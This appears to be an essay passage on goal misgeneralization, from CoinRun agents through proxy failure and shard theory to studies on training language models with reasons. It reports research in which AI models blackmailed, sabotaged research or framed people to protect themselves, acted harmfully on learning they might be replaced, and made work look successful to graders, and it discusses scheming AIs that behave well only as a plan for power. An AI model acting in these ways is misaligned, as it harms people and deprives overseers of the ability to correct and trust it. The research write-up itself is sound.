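*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem. In the best known, an agent played CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

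An agent that ignores the coin will often collect it anyway, because the coin lies in its path. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small advantage may just reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was running right or heading for the wall. Their training method used an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The researchers then made it possible to pass through the wall. An actor seeking the critic's highest estimate would have stopped in front of the wall, but this one ran through it all 114 times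 it got there. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would therefore have given the wrong answer.

Other agents in the study picked up other cues. One learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Another earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

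In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by another team, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were. The toy example suggests one reason why a few levels can have a large effect. The update is largest after actions that the policy made unlikely, so a rewarded run to the left would change the score more than 20 times as much as a rewarded run to the right. But mazes needed more variation. Agents kept using the top-right corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

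These remedies work only if developers know which cue to vary. *CoinRun* describes a method called ACE that needs less guidance. The ACE agent kept learning in levels where the coins had been moved, but it received no information about reward there. It went back for coins that the standard agent missed. However, it still had to encounter the changed levels, and developers can't arrange that for changes they haven't thought of.

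### When the reward is itself a stand-in

In 2023, Yohan John and colleagues used the term "proxy failure" for a problem they saw in both brains and institutions. A system that pursues a goal through a measurable stand-in tends to end up serving the stand-in at the goal's expense. For example, a school judged by exam results may neglect whatever the exams leave out. John and colleagues give drug addiction as one example from the brain.

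Developers may reward something other than what they want, and an agent may learn to pursue something other than what they reward. Proxy failure usually refers to the first problem, in which the agent scores well while doing the wrong thing. CoinRun is a related failure of the second kind. The reward was exactly right, but the agent scored badly on the new levels because it had learned to pursue something else.

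Both gaps can affect the same agent. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that today's models try to make their work look successful mainly because training rewards the appearance of success when graders can't properly check difficult tasks. It adds that training a model's character has not overcome this in practice. It leaves open how much of the problem would remain with perfect grading, and so how much is due to the second gap.

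Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, a commentary on the proxy failure article, points out a difficulty in calling a learned preference a failure. Natural selection shaped what animals find rewarding, but it is far too slow to guide choices within a lifetime, so people's actual goals have to rest on reward. The brain reinforces an addiction in the same way as a useful preference. Ainslie suggests that we can recognise addiction only by its time course, because the preference is temporary. A stable preference would look like any other goal, except that it eventually reduces fitness. The CoinRun agent's preference for running right is stable. It is a mistake only relative to what the designers intended, so developers can't expect to find a sign of error inside the agent.

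### An innate teacher

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks AI developers could learn from the way brains produce their own rewards. An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains that he divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, can do little at birth and gradually builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It produces reflexes and sends the signals that the learning subsystem learns from. It can also detect threats, using the superior colliculus, before the cortex has learned what they look like.

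People feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, though evolution could not have built in a detector for "a scientist I admire". Byrnes proposes that learned circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, connect such learned concepts to innate reactions. Each assessor learns to predict one innate signal from activity in the learning subsystem. Innate circuits may make a baby laugh when it detects a little danger but is basically safe, as when someone tickles it. An assessor that learns to predict this laughter can later respond to jokes and awkward silences. Byrnes explains the salt-starved rats similarly. An assessor predicted salt, and innate circuits that registered the shortage overrode the rats' learned aversion to the lever.

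Some anatomy fits this theory. A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of a learning centre. This is evidence for many separate teaching signals, but not for Thought Assessors in particular. The essay, though sympathetic to Byrnes, acknowledges that the details are far from validated and that testing them might take years of large brain-mapping projects.

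Byrnes expects advanced AI to end up with a similar design, and wants researchers to work out a steering subsystem that would give it social motives instead of selfish ones. Language models do not learn this way. Their recent progress makes it easier to believe that they can become generally intelligent anyway, and if they can, the theory will be much less useful for making AI safe.

A well-designed steering subsystem would not remove the CoinRun problem either, because an assessor also learns from whatever cues accompany its signal. But an animal has two advantages over the CoinRun agent. Its innate signals keep correcting it throughout its life, and separate signals for salt, pain or company give it more information about an outcome than a single score could.

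### Many dispositions or one goal?

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, treats attraction to particular cues as the normal result of training. It holds that rewards leave an agent with many dispositions, or "shards", which become active in certain situations and then bid for control of behaviour. A shard can be as simple as running right, or it can involve planning for an outcome, such as getting cheese when cheese is near. The theory resembles the account of competing bids in the basal ganglia, and it fits the maze agent that was drawn both to nearby cheese and to the top-right corner.

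Others expect a capable agent to settle on one consistent goal. *Scheming AIs*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes the difference as one between "clean" and "messy" goal-directedness. A clean agent has something like a slot that holds its goal, and a separate engine that can reason about how to achieve whatever goal is in the slot. A messy agent is a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, in which it is hard to tell goals from skills or beliefs. Carlsmith presents this as a spectrum, admits that the distinction isn't fully clear, and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle.

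People want AI to handle new tasks and unexpected obstacles, and explicit reasoning about means and ends suits this better than heuristics that work only in familiar settings. This is the main argument that dispositions will merge into something cleaner. For the key-collecting agent, "collect every key" is an excellent rule with three keys and six chests, but with six keys and three chests it wastes half the effort. An agent trained on every mixture of keys and chests would do better to work out how many keys it needed. Conflicting dispositions can also cancel each other's effects, and training tends to remove whatever lowers the reward.

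Carlsmith also gives reasons to expect some of the mess to remain. Heuristics are fast, and in familiar situations they can beat explicit reasoning. A bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts might fail in another market. This applies to very capable AI too, because every real agent has limited time and experience. Values can also be part of a skill. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people who take a job on a factory farm, an animal lover who wants to donate the wages and someone who enjoys the work. The animal lover would probably do the job worse, however hard they tried, because compassion affects what they notice and how they handle the animals.

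There is a stronger case that training produces a single general ability to reason towards goals than that it produces a single overriding goal. An agent that does many jobs needs to reason towards many different goals, but it doesn't need an overriding goal of its own to do so. Many separate dispositions could still determine which goal it reasons towards at a given moment, much as hunger or a passing remark can change what a person is trying to do.

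Whether an agent is clean or messy affects how hard it is to change what it pursues. If it is clean, a small adjustment to the slot could redirect everything it does, for better or worse. If it is messy, training has to alter many habits, tastes and patterns of attention, and may miss some of them. Carlsmith adds that an AI that behaved well only as part of a long-term plan to gain power would need to be cleaner than many useful AIs, because its good behaviour would have to depend on a calculation it could later reverse.

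### Teaching language models reasons

With language models, researchers can compare training on good behaviour with training on the reasons for it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional tests in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to protect itself or its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests before the researchers trained it further on different sets of examples.

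| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Behaving well in dilemmas like those in the tests | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

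The advice examples did as well as 28 times as much test-like material, although in them the user had to decide what to do. This suggests that training did not simply attach good behaviour to situations that look a certain way, since the examples most like the tests should then have worked best. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without this step the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

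Training a model on dilemmas like those in the tests can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the dilemmas.

Other findings in the study suggest that incidental cues still mattered. Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' training against harmful behaviour also used chats without tools, whereas the tests gave the AI tools. Adding tool descriptions to the training chats and making the instructions more varied improved behaviour in the tests faster, even though the tools were of no use in those chats.

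Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated reasons from behaviour more cleanly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small language model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents said the preferences came from liking affordable things, and the other's said they came from liking American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The copies learned different values from the same conversations because they had learned different reasons for the cheese preferences.

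The method also worked on more serious behaviour. Li and colleagues tested models that acted as a company's email agent and discovered that they might be replaced. Training on explanatory documents and then on example conversations cut harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the examples alone reduced them nearly as much. Adding more detailed rules to the documents also made the models behave better in new situations, though explanations were better at stopping them from twisting a rule to justify harm.

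OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well and another on the same number about AIs that behaved badly. Both copies then went through reasoning training, mainly in mathematics and coding. As expected, the first copy gave better answers to multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. In most conversational tests, the two copies behaved about equally well. When they worked as agents, neither differed significantly overall from a copy trained without such documents.

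These results may be compatible. OpenAI's documents described what AIs did in fictional situations and why, while Li and colleagues taught a model the principles it was supposed to follow and then gave it examples of following them. OpenAI deliberately left out any later safety training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but their tasks rewarded harmless behaviour. What a model learns from documents may therefore last only if the model uses it in later training.

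Anthropic's *Persona selection model* offers one explanation of why advice to users might change how a model acts. It holds that a model learns from text to imitate many human-like characters, and later training selects one of them. Good advice would then strengthen a character who also acts well. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* objects that after a huge amount of reinforcement learning, such a character will no longer resemble a person with the same traits, because no person learns that way. OpenAI's finding that reasoning training mattered more than the documents somewhat supports this objection.

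Evidence on how well alignment training generalizes is mixed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents found training methods that reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The improvements carried over to new tests, longer conversations and models up to 4.7 times larger, but researchers already knew how to measure these failures. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. We would expect this if much of the training strengthened responses to particular cues.

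### Two approaches to training

A developer who thinks of an agent as a set of competing dispositions should concentrate on what triggers each one. That means varying all incidental details, such as names, tools and layout, and including cases where a tempting cue leads away from the intended outcome, as happened when the coins were placed randomly. It also means checking which features of a situation trigger good behaviour as well as bad, because good behaviour that depends on a chat window will disappear when there isn't one.

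A developer who thinks the agent represents a goal should focus on teaching it the right one. They would explain the intended outcome and the reasons for it before giving examples. They would then look for a representation of that outcome inside the network and check that editing that representation redirects the agent's behaviour. They would use varied examples too, but mainly to rule out other goals. An agent that had learned the right goal should pursue it even in settings unlike any it had trained in.

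*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) suggests that safety may not require getting an AI's motives exactly right, because an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. This makes the task easier, but developers would still have to know which inputs matter. The CoinRun agent seemed well behaved until researchers moved the coin.

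The cheese experiment is hard to explain if training only links responses to surface cues, because both models saw the same cues and learned the same responses. Nor would a single represented goal easily explain the effects of a changed name or an unused tool. But a more flexible selection account can accommodate both findings. The documents may have taught the first model to notice affordability, so that the cheese conversations strengthened its response to cheapness in general. The advice may have taught Claude to start writing about ethics whenever it recognised a dilemma, and a harmful action would then no longer fit the text.

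A version of outcome devaluation could help separate these explanations. An experimenter could tell the first cheese model that cream cheese now costs more than Brie. If the model chooses cheeses because they are affordable, it should switch to Brie without further training, while the pro-American model should not. If it sticks with cream cheese but still prefers cheap cars, it has probably learned several separate preferences with a common theme. For Claude, the experimenter could put the same harm in a dull spreadsheet task that isn't marked as an ethical dilemma. A model that cares about the harm should avoid it once it understands what the numbers mean, but one that responds to the familiar signs of a dilemma would probably continue the task.
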